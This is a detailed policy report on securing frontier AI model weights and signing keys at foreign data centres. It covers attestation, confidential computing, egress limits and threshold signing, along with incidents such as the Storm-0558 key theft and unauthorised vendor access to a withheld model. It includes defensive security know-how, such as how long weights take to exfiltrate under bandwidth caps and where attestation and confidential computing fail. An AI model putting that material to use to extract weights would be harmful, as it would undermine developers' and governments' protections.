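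Developers' stated goals have since become more ambitious. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had begun two "moonshot R&D" projects by April 2026. Anthropic redacts the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot easily judge the company's progress.

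In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would take help from national security agencies, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, later proposed a national programme to reach it. Such help is harder to give abroad, because American agencies could vet staff and inspect buildings in Virginia but would need the host's permission to do the same in Abu Dhabi.

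*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, is the most detailed plan so far. The task force that published it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave must be in a single building, on a network with no outside connections.

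That last condition rules out most of the foreign sites described earlier. A data centre in Frankfurt that answers customers' questions over the internet cannot be cut off from it. The draft is meant for a developer's own research and internal use, and Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it was an open question whether a developer could serve a model at all at SL5. A foreign research office could in principle join the isolated network if it met the same building standards, which come from US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Those rules require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. In a foreign city, the responder would probably be a local guard or the local police.

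### Fewer copies, and less valuable ones

The most reliable measure is to send fewer copies abroad. RAND notes that strong security around one copy achieves little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Researchers in London can often work with a model on servers in the United States, through software that lets them run experiments but makes it difficult to copy the weights. RAND expects such an interface at SL3 and above. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen.

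This protects the weights but not the knowledge of how to build them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can be passed on in a short conversation. A developer that keeps every copy of its weights in Virginia could still leak a good deal of this knowledge through its London office.

If a customer's residency rules require a copy of the model in a particular country, the developer can still put an older or weaker model there. OpenAI offers some organisations "inference residency", which keeps the chips that process their conversations, and therefore a copy of the model, in a region they choose. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 for customers who chose the UAE. By then GPT-5.6 was running in India. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock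 now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced on 18 August that two versions, Terra and Luna, would process requests only within the country, in regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad.

By 26 November, OpenAI had made the GPT-5.6 family available in the UAE as well. It gave no reason for the earlier limit, which could have been due to a chip shortage or a slow rollout, so the limit is weak evidence of a security policy. But it shows that a developer can offer different models in different countries without withdrawing from any of them.

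A developer loses less if the model copied abroad is an older one, and nothing if its weights are already public. Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026) concerns models whose weights OpenAI has published, so people can get them without copying them from the Abu Dhabi clusters.

The protection from using only older models weakens as customers ask for newer ones. In the UAE, the limit to GPT-5.2 ended less than three months after the end of August. An older model can also still be dangerous, because if it could find serious software flaws when it was new, it can still find them in software that nobody has fixed.

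The risks depend on what a site does as well as which country it is in. Brookings considers them greatest at sites where developers train frontier models or run them for research. Such a site may hold unreleased models and the software used to train them, whereas a site that only serves customers needs just the finished model.

### Keys that stay at home

A developer can also store encrypted weights abroad and keep the decryption key at headquarters, an arrangement that US export law treats leniently. This works well for backups, but a machine that runs the model needs the key. Attestation gives the developer a way to decide which machines to trust with it.

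The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with that key. The machine sends the signed fingerprint to a server at headquarters, which checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the software is on the developer's approved list. If so, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only that chip can open.

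With this system, if the operator copied the encrypted file to another machine or loaded software that saves the weights to a drive, headquarters would refuse to send the key. Headquarters also gets a record of every machine that has received a key. A local manager who has no way to obtain the key has much less to give a government that demands it.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If an approved program has a flaw, an intruder can exploit it after the key arrives. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could extract data by combining operations that are each allowed, and they say current chips cannot prevent this. The worst failure would be the theft of a chip's identity key. The thief could then make an ordinary computer look like an approved machine, and headquarters would send it the key to the weights.

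### Hiding the weights from the operator

These measures fail if the operator can read the decrypted weights in the machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the decrypted data in a protected area and blocks other software from reading it, including software controlled by the machine's administrator. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but they did not think it was ready for production use. RAND included it in its SL4 security level.

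NVIDIA and Google now sell versions of confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. The protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the security of the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may also get past them. Commercial suppliers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, and researchers have published attacks that defeat confidential computing when the attacker has physical access to the machine.

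Physical access matters less when the operator is an ordinary company. A physical attack takes specialist skill and equipment, and if the developer found out, the operator could lose its contracts and face a lawsuit. Confidential computing may well be enough to keep such a company's administrators away from the weights.

A hostile host state has the machines, can hire specialists and has little to fear from a lawsuit. It can also practise on identical chips bought legally, and it only has to succeed once. A developer should therefore assume that a capable host state could eventually read any weights run on its territory, and should send only models it could accept losing to that state.

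Better hardware could change this. The draft standard calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response. It also points to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not rely on the main processor. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so a developer choosing a site in late 2026 has to judge the site by the chips it can buy now.

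### A second approver in another country

A developer can require two people to approve any operation that could expose the weights. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation among its security measures, and the draft standard requires it for sensitive operations on the most important models and their keys. The system should enforce the rule technically, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone, because otherwise an administrator could skip the second approval.

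Having the two people in different countries would help protect copies held abroad, though the draft does not require it. If exporting a model from a London server takes approval from one engineer in London and another in California, someone who bribes the London engineer still needs the California engineer's approval. British officials could threaten the London engineer with prison but would find it much harder to pressure the one in California.

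If exporting the weights requires a second person's approval, that person has to understand the request well enough to notice that something is wrong. Otherwise, an engineer in London who is under a secrecy order could describe the export as routine maintenance, and a colleague in California might approve it without suspecting anything.

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department shows how supervision of foreign staff can fall short. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered commands for them. Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based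 engineers for this work.

Under the arrangement ProPublica reported, a company could follow a nationality rule while the person with the technical knowledge, and most of the practical control, was in another country. ProPublica did not show that anyone had used the arrangement for spying. The draft standard has a similar weakness, since it lets outside technicians into the most secure areas if a cleared employee accompanies them and the company logs what they do. The escort has to be a good enough engineer to follow the work, and good engineers may not want to spend their days escorting technicians.

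A second approver also has no effect on someone who bypasses the approval system, for example by taking the server apart.

### Limiting the traffic out

Weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the model. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits of this kind in place. The draft standard calls for hardware to enforce them, because an intruder who controlled the software could raise the limit.

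One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed in bits per second gives the time needed to send it. A thief can shorten the time by compressing the weights from 8 bits each to 4, which halves the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. If the developer keeps identical copies at 12 sites, a thief who has broken into all of them can also shorten it by taking a different twelfth of the file from each.

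| Outgoing limit at each site | One terabyte from one site | Compressed to half a terabyte | One terabyte from 12 sites at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 18.5 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 7.7 days |

The last column shows another reason to keep fewer copies. Twelve sites that each look well protected can together leak a model in about a week.

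The developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below the service's own output, or customers would stop getting answers. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second for all its users, at about four bytes each, or 3.2 megabits per second. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need 29 days to send a terabyte, and customers would complain immediately. A thief using only a tenth of the connection might go unnoticed, but would need about 290 days.

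Real services are harder to protect because the limit on outgoing data has to allow for the busiest hour of the day, which leaves spare capacity at night that could be used to copy the weights. Images and video also need a higher limit because they take up far more space than text. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and they suggest shrinking the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. Some of RAND's experts called these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

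For a text service, the optimists seem closer to the truth, at least when the thief works over the network. But a 93-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time, and Linwei Ding's copying at Google went on for much longer. The limit also applies only to the connection it is installed on, so an operator can bypass it by attaching another cable, or a technician by carrying out a drive.

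### Switching the model off from home

If the developer stops trusting a site, it can try to disable the model remotely, for example by sending a command to erase the weights and the key. But the site can block the command by disconnecting the machine from the network, and a host state planning to seize the machine would probably do that first.

A better method is to make permission to run the weights expire. Headquarters gives the machine a key that is valid for, say, 24 hours, and the machine must attest again each day to get a new one. If no new key arrives, the approved software erases the weights from memory and stops. Disconnecting the machine from headquarters would then disable the model instead of keeping it running. If the hardware protections held and local managers had not already copied the weights, managers who broke with headquarters would have at most a day to prepare, compared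 with the five months Nexperia's managers had.

Shorter periods give the developer more control but make the service less reliable. If the key lasts an hour, a damaged undersea cable or a fault at headquarters could shut down every foreign site within the hour. Customers may also fear that a US order could cut them off, the same worry that led Microsoft to promise a Swiss copy of its code. A developer cannot keep full control and fully reassure these customers, because headquarters cannot reliably switch off a site that can run without it.

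### Access through a vendor

Someone who only wants to use a model may not need to copy it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cyberattacks. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

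Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group reportedly got in by combining that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessing where the model was. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that the company had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

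These reports contain no evidence that the group copied the weights. It seems to have used the model much as an authorised tester would, so encryption, attestation and traffic limits would probably not have kept it out. Better control of contractors' accounts would have been more useful. A developer can tie each login to one person and one device, give contractors access only to the models they are working on, and watch for unusual use. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make.

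The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so for two weeks Anthropic had either not noticed the access or not managed to block it. But Anthropic could still close the account. If the vendor had held the weights and the group had copied them, Anthropic could not have stopped the group from using them. Developers should therefore give contractors access through an interface whenever the work allows it, though the interface also needs guarding.

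### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The Iranian strikes of 1 March 2026 raised a different risk, that neither the developer nor the cloud company would fully control the building for a time. Brookings reports that AWS confirmed structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fire suppression systems at its sites. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. In September, according to EnterpriseAM, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones (separate groups of data centres within a region).

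There appears to be no public report that anyone took model weights from the damaged buildings, or that frontier weights were in them. A developer whose foreign copy is destroyed is also much better off than a bank that loses its only records, because the developer still has the original at home and can load the model elsewhere once it finds enough chips.

The greater danger to the weights comes after the attack. Firefighters, soldiers, repair crews and salvage firms may all enter a damaged data centre, and the locks, cameras and access logs may not be working. Headquarters may be unable to erase the machines remotely or find out which drives survived. The developer can accept the loss of encrypted drives if the keys are in the United States, but it has to account for every drive that holds readable weights, and it may never be sure whether a missing one burned or was stolen.

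## Who should hold the signing keys, and how?

Most signing keys can stay at headquarters. But a foreign site that has to keep working without headquarters needs its own keys, and the host state can order the site's staff to use them. The risk to the developer of placing a key abroad depends on what the key authorises.

### What the keys authorise

The newest use of signing keys is to sign the model itself. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software calculates a fingerprint of every file and lists the fingerprints in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, so a change to a single weight makes the check fail. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable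 Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025.

Customers need the signature because they cannot judge a model by looking at it. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) points out that malicious code in a model becomes apparent only when somebody runs the model. A foreign holder of the model-signing key could retrain a model to write insecure programs, sign it, and pass it off as the developer's original.

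The format protects only stored files. Sharif notes in an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body that it does not cover a model's answers. A customer using a model through a cloud service therefore cannot use the signature to check which model is replying.

Developers and their suppliers also sign software, logins, server certificates and the rules for attestation:

| Key | What its signature authorises | What a holder abroad could do |
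|---|---|---|
| Model-signing key | A model file as the developer's own | Pass off an altered model as genuine |
| Code-signing key | An application or update | Distribute malware under the developer's name |
| Token-signing key | A login | Log in as anyone the key covers, perhaps including staff who can download weights |
| Certificate authority key | A certificate linking a web address to a server | Impersonate the developer's servers, if the holder can also redirect traffic to a false one |
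| Attestation policy key | The list of software that may receive decryption keys | Approve a program that saves the decrypted weights to a drive |

The keys that sign login tokens and attestation policies need the most protection. An attacker can use a forged login or a false entry on the approved list to get the weights, and the developer cannot revoke stolen weights.

None of these signatures stops a stolen copy from running. The program that loads a model checks the model's signature, and a thief can use a program that skips the check. Chips could check the signature instead, much as an iPhone will not start an operating system that Apple has not signed. AI chips generally check their own firmware this way, but not the models they run.

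Even a chip that did check signatures would accept the stolen file, because the file is genuine and its signature is copied with it. To block stolen copies, the chip would have to require a separate signed permission that names that chip and expires after a set time. The developer would then have to protect another key, the one that signs these permissions, since anyone who held it could authorise stolen copies to run.

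### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, published the fullest public account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

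When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft's identity system signs a token, and the mail server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. With the key used to sign these tokens, the group could sign its own. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It also accessed the mailboxes of the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs US export controls.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and stopped replacing them after the manual process led to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no alarm to alert the responsible teams that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft listed its consumer and business keys in one place, and the software that checked tokens did not properly distinguish between them. Mail servers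 used by companies and governments therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft offered only with a premium licence at the time. Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, and the group almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggests it had lost access. Microsoft could act this fast because its own servers check the tokens, so customers did not have to update anything first.

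Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 theories and published one, a leaked crash file, as the most probable. It later admitted that it had found no crash file containing the key. A developer with sites in several countries that could not trace such a theft would not know which site had lost the key, or whether the replacement was safe there. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends logging all access to such keys and keeping the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

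### Limiting what one key can do

The Board also recommends storing keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules (HSMs), where practical. A program sends the HSM a fingerprint, and the HSM returns a signature without releasing the key. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone tries to open the device. An intruder connected to the HSM can still misuse the key, but only until the developer cuts off access.

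An HSM cannot detect whether a signing request is legitimate. In 2020 SolarWinds, an American software company, discovered that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into its build system. SolarWinds had signed the code as part of its own updates and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers. Similarly, even if a host state's experts could not break into an HSM, the state can order local staff to sign something with it.

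Giving each region its own key limits the effect of such an order. If machines in Singapore reject the Frankfurt key, a signature that German authorities obtain in Frankfurt won't work there. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests limiting keys to individual customers in some cases, and reports that Oracle's cloud already gives each customer its own key pair. But separate keys help only if the machines that check signatures enforce the separation, which Microsoft's failed to do with its consumer and business keys.

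Developers can also avoid storing a long-lived key. OpenSSF supports signing models with Sigstore, an open-source signing system, as well as with ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A host state that demanded the key a week later would not get a usable one. However, whoever controls the logins can sign models, and a group that could forge the right login tokens, as Storm-0558 forged Microsoft's, could get a new certificate whenever it wanted.

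Sigstore also records signatures and certificates in a log, so that a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model in the company's name. For this to work, customers' software has to reject any signature missing from the log, since the insider could otherwise avoid recording one. The developer has to monitor the log too, and will see a bad signature only after someone has made it. Headquarters can use the log to detect bad signatures made at a foreign site, even when a secrecy order stops the local staff from reporting them.

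### OpenAI's two replacements

OpenAI replaced code-signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. The first replacement followed the attack on the Axios library. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) attributes the attack to actors believed to be linked to North Korea. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not taken the Mac certificate, partly because of when their program ran during the signing job. The company replaced the certificate anyway and scheduled full revocation for 8 May.

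Five days after that date, OpenAI announced the second replacement. Malware on two employees' devices had reached code repositories that contained signing certificates for its iPhone, Mac and Windows applications, and OpenAI said its Android signing key was also affected. After the Axios attack, the company had begun rolling out settings that would have blocked the malicious download, but the two devices did not have them yet.

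In both incidents, malware got into systems that contained signing material. HSMs could have kept the keys out of the repositories, although malware in the build process might still have requested a signature. The incidents are better evidence of exposure than of harm, because OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the keys in either case.

Revocation also causes trouble for legitimate users. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complained that their Mac had moved OpenAI's Codex application to the bin. An Apple support employee replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

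Some businesses allow only approved applications on their Macs. OpenAI told them that they might not need to change anything if they checked only its Team ID, which identifies it as a developer. Those that checked the certificate's fingerprint had to switch to the new certificate's fingerprint. Checking only the Team ID is more convenient, but it cannot distinguish the new certificate from a stolen old one, so businesses that do this depend on Apple to block the old one.

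At an air-gapped site, such as a Gemini installation in Singapore, somebody would have to carry in the revocation notice. Even connected software often accepts a certificate when it cannot reach the revocation service, because otherwise a fault in that service would stop everyone's work.

Short-lived certificates expire even if the machine never receives a revocation notice, but the machine needs an accurate clock to enforce the expiry, and whoever controls an isolated machine can set its clock back. Signed software also often carries a trusted timestamp showing that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid, so machines may accept it for years after the certificate expires. A local manager who has broken with headquarters has no reason to install a revocation. Arm China's chief executive, for example, kept the company seal after he was dismissed.

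### Splitting a key between countries

Threshold signing lets a developer divide control of a key among several countries. It splits the key into *n* shares, and any *t* of them are enough to make a signature.

The usual method is to hide the key in a mathematical curve. If five holders must agree, the developer chooses a random polynomial of degree four, a curve that any five points determine. The key is the curve's value at zero, and each holder receives a different point on the curve. Five holders can work out the key from their points, but four learn nothing about it because their points fit every possible key.

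In a full threshold scheme, each holder uses their share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and software combines the parts into an ordinary signature without reassembling the key. The holders can also generate the shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists anywhere. This is important for the foreign holders because if headquarters generates the key and then splits it, headquarters could keep a complete copy and sign without them.

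A country that holds *s* shares can sign alone if *s* is at least *t*. It can block a signature if fewer than *t* shares are held elsewhere, that is, if *s* is greater than *n* − *t*.

Suppose an American developer creates seven shares and requires five. It keeps three at home and places two in Britain and two in Singapore. A country or group then needs five shares to sign and more than two to block:

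| Who acts together | Shares | Can they sign? | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | No | Yes |
| Britain or Singapore alone | 2 | No | No |
| Britain and Singapore | 4 | No | Yes |
| United States and either one | 5 | Yes | Yes |

With the shares divided this way, five is the only threshold that gives the United States a veto without giving one to Britain or Singapore individually. At a threshold of four, Britain and Singapore could sign without the United States. At six, either of them could block a signature alone, because the other two countries hold only five shares between them.

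The scheme can survive the loss of either foreign site, but signing would then require every remaining share. If a disaster destroyed all three American shares, the remaining four would be too few to sign with, and the developer would have to replace the key on every machine that trusts it. Backing up the shares would help, but the backups could also be stolen.

### The internet's root key

The best-known key under shared control protects the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Computers use this key, called the root key, directly or through other keys to check that the addresses are genuine. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, keeps it in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in California and Virginia.

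Each ICANN site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community in several countries. At least three must take part before the hardware security module (HSM) will work. ICANN normally holds four key ceremonies a year and broadcasts them online. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the secret that protects the backups, and any five of them can help restore the key.

A ceremony needs only three of the seven officers at a site. Five would have to stay away to stop it, so one country's officers could not easily do so. Three of the seven backup volunteers could block a recovery, but ICANN needs them only if it loses its working copies.

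ICANN's volunteers are international, but each HSM holds the complete key, and the officers' smart cards only unlock it. Both sites and ICANN itself are in the United States. The arrangement therefore protects the key better against secret misuse by a few insiders than against the American government.

In April 2020 the pandemic prevented most officers from travelling. Some sent ICANN's staff in the United States the keys to the safe deposit boxes that held their smart cards. The staff held the ceremony without them and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. ICANN acted openly, and the domain name system kept working. But a developer that shares a key with foreign holders will need an emergency procedure too, and that procedure could return control to headquarters just when the foreign holders want to object.

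### How a split key can fail

In the seven-share example, the American veto works only if all three American holders refuse to sign. If one gives in, Britain and Singapore can combine that share with their four to sign. An American holder who attends a meeting in London could face a British order there, and a holder with relatives in Singapore may be open to pressure without leaving home. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping each share in an HSM that works only in its assigned building and by forbidding remote signing while a holder is abroad.

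A court may also direct its order at the parent company. If all seven holders work for the same group, an American judge could decide that the parent controls every share and order it to obtain five approvals. It is unsettled whether American courts can compel a company to sign software, and splitting the key does not resolve this. The parent could threaten to dismiss a British holder who refused. An independent trustee with a contractual right to refuse would be harder to pressure, as would a holder whom British law forbids to sign. A split also offers no protection when enough governments want the same signature. The United States and Britain have five shares between them, which is enough to sign without Singapore.

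Key holders can also approve something harmful even if they are all honest. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer. The hackers had altered the web page that the approvers used, so it displayed a routine transaction while their devices signed a different one. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

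Holders of a code-signing key can protect themselves by each compiling the source code on their own machine and comparing the fingerprints of the results. This confirms that the application matches the source code, but someone still has to check that the source code is safe. Repeating the training of a frontier model for such a check would be too expensive, so holders of a key for signing model weights would have to compare the model's fingerprint with one recorded at the end of training and rely on tests of the model's behavior.

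### Regional autonomy and the home veto

A developer cannot let a foreign region sign alone and also keep a home veto over the same key. To sign alone, the region needs at least *t* shares. That leaves at most *n* − *t* for everyone else, which is too few to block a signature. The developer has to choose between the two or use more than one key.

Amazon chose autonomy for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened to customers on 15 January 2026, according to *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026). Before the launch, AWS set up a separate European certificate authority, whose keys authenticate the cloud's servers (AWS, 2025). Outside auditors watched the ceremony that established it. AWS keeps all the key material in the EU, and only EU residents can operate the system. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* names a German company, Amazon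 European Sovereign Cloud Trust Services GmbH, as the holder of the certificates.

When the cloud opened, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had not yet tested whether it could run while disconnected from the rest of AWS, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. AWS ran its own test on 24 October 2026. ETN's *AWS todisti* reports that the company cut the connection to its global network for several hours and shut off a system that transfers limited operational data. Staff in the EU ran the cloud with its own hardware and software, and AWS said that customers' applications worked normally. The test is good evidence that the cloud can survive a short disconnection, but weaker evidence that it could survive a long dispute in which the American parent withholds software updates or orders its German companies to stop.

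The certificates also depended on the United States for a time. In spring 2026, Amazon Trust Services was still waiting for the European certificate authorities to be added to the public lists that browsers use to decide which authorities to trust. Until then, browsers would trust the European certificates because Amazon's existing authorities, which are designated as American, had cross-signed them. A US order to revoke the cross-signatures could therefore have made many browsers reject the European cloud's servers, even though every European key was in Europe. Once the lists included the European authorities, this dependence on Amazon would end, but the companies that make the most widely used browsers are also American.

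Amazon also still owns the German companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) calls the new cloud a tremendous advance but notes that Amazon in the United States has overall control. By default, German law lets the owners of a GmbH, a private limited company, give its managing directors lawful, binding instructions. Harald Wehnes, a computer science professor quoted in AFP's *Amazon expands 'sovereign cloud' in Europe* (2026), called the project "sovereignty washing" because American law can still require American companies to disclose data. AWS replied that customers can encrypt their data and that its employees cannot read it. The European certificate authority does little to settle that dispute, because its role is to help the cloud keep operating, not to protect stored data against a US order.

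With TikTok, the host state wanted a local company to control what the foreign developer released. TikTok began negotiating with the US government in January 2021 and submitted its final proposal in August 2022. Under that plan, Oracle would inspect the source code, compile the American app and send it to the app stores. Engineers in Beijing could write code for the app but could not release it to Americans themselves. The Justice Department argued in 2024 that this was not enough. It said that the source code ran to some two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated the review would take three years. Since January 2026 Oracle has been the security partner of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, and it helps review the code. It is unclear whether Oracle or the venture holds the key that signs the app.

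An AI developer could face a similar demand from a host state. If the developer gives the local reviewer its only release key, the reviewer can publish altered software in the developer's name. A safer design requires signatures from both, so that neither can release software without the other's approval. The reviewer still has to understand what it is signing, and the Justice Department's main doubt about Oracle was whether it could.

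The best arrangement depends on how often a key is used. Developers sign new models, software releases and changes to the attestation policy fairly rarely, so these signatures can wait for approval from people in two countries, and headquarters should keep a veto. Logins at a busy site must be signed far too often for that, so the site needs a key in a local HSM that works only for its own region and has no authority over the systems that store weights.

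Headquarters can keep some control over the regional key by certifying it for a limited period. A very short period would make the site depend on its connection to headquarters, as it would with expiring permission to run the weights. A one-year certificate would let the site keep running through most disputes, including one in which its managers had stopped obeying headquarters. For a site that only serves customers in a friendly country, a few months seems reasonable, because that will often give the two governments time to negotiate.

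## What can governments settle between themselves?

In negotiations over a foreign site, the home state has the most to gain from a promise that the host government will not use its legal powers to obtain the weights or keys there. A developer can't get this promise by contract, because a contractor cannot bind its own government. Inspections at the site and the recovery of stolen copies also depend on the host government.

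States have made promises of this kind about government databases and military secrets, but no public agreement appears to extend them to a private developer's weights.

### Data embassies

Estonia runs most of its public services online and worries that an invasion or cyberattack could destroy its records. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies of those records there, including its population, land and business registers. EnterpriseAM reports that this "data embassy" has operated since 2019 and that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval.

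The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg borrows from diplomatic law. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a host state may not enter an embassy without permission or search its archives. A room of servers in a Luxembourg data centre is not an embassy, so the two governments wrote similar protection into their own treaty. Luxembourg may not search, requisition or seize the premises. The treaty binds the Luxembourg state, including its police and courts, and protects the Estonian government's data and the rooms that hold it. If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could protest, negotiate or bring a claim under international law, but it could not enter the building by force.

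Those remedies can achieve little even for ordinary embassies. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, with their government's support, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the building and its archives. Iran ignored the ruling. The embassy's staff had shredded many of their secret papers, but the Iranians pieced them back together and published them. A host government that broke into a data embassy could copy a model with far less work.

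As written, the Luxembourg agreement protects only what belongs to the Estonian state, so it could not cover a private company's weights. But states can grant immunities by treaty to almost anyone. The United States and the UAE could agree to bar Emirati officials from a room in Abu Dhabi that holds an American developer's weights and decryption keys.

The host would have good reasons to refuse. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says running sensitive workloads on another country's territory, where that country's government cannot see them, is "a big ask". Estonia's copies are mostly a backup, but a model serving the public handles local customers' conversations, which the police may need to investigate a crime. A treaty could address this concern by protecting the weights and keys while leaving the logs under local law. The developer might also object, because the American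 government would probably want some control over a room whose immunity it had negotiated.

### Host laws that give up jurisdiction

A host can also make the promise in its own legislation. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create three types of protected data centre. A "private hub" would be for a foreign government's own use, much like Estonia's. An "extended hub" would let an operator approved by the foreign government serve customers under that government's laws. Both would need an agreement between the two states. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' content under the law of a foreign state the kingdom had designated, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that state's court orders.

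The virtual hub is the closest fit for a developer. If an American company rented servers from a Saudi provider, its weights would probably count as customer content. Its position would be less clear if it owned the data centre, because it would then be the provider. The draft law also let the kingdom act where its own security or sovereignty was at stake, which is when a developer would most want the protection. The regulator's consultation closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has since adopted the law.

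Since 2018, Bahrain has had a law similar to the virtual hub. If Bahrain has designated a foreign customer's country, the data that customer stores with cloud providers in Bahrain falls under the law and courts of that country. A law like this is weaker than a treaty because the host can repeal it alone. It also replaces one government's powers with another's. An American developer in a virtual hub might be safe from a Saudi order, but an American court could get Saudi help in enforcing its own orders.

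### How allies share military secrets

Governments have much more practice at protecting secrets they deliberately give to each other. The United States has security-of-information agreements with dozens of countries. Under a typical agreement, such as the 2007 one with Japan, the recipient must protect classified military information about as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose and get permission before passing it to a third country. Contractors who receive the information need security clearances. The recipient must report and investigate any loss, and each side's security officials may visit the other to review its procedures.

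These agreements bind both governments and include a form of inspection, which is unnecessary under the Luxembourg agreement. They usually set no penalty. The governments settle disputes by consultation, and the real sanction is that the sender may stop sharing. This works well for allies who expect to need each other's secrets for decades. It would also suit model weights fairly well, since a partner that lost one model might not receive the next.

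Model weights are hard to bring into the classification system. Executive Order 13526, which governs most American classification, lets the government classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model built for the Defense Department might qualify, but a developer's ordinary commercial model would not. Nuclear weapons design information is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can make it secret even when it is developed privately. Congress would have to pass a similar law for weights, and even then a developer could hardly run a classified model for the public in Frankfurt.

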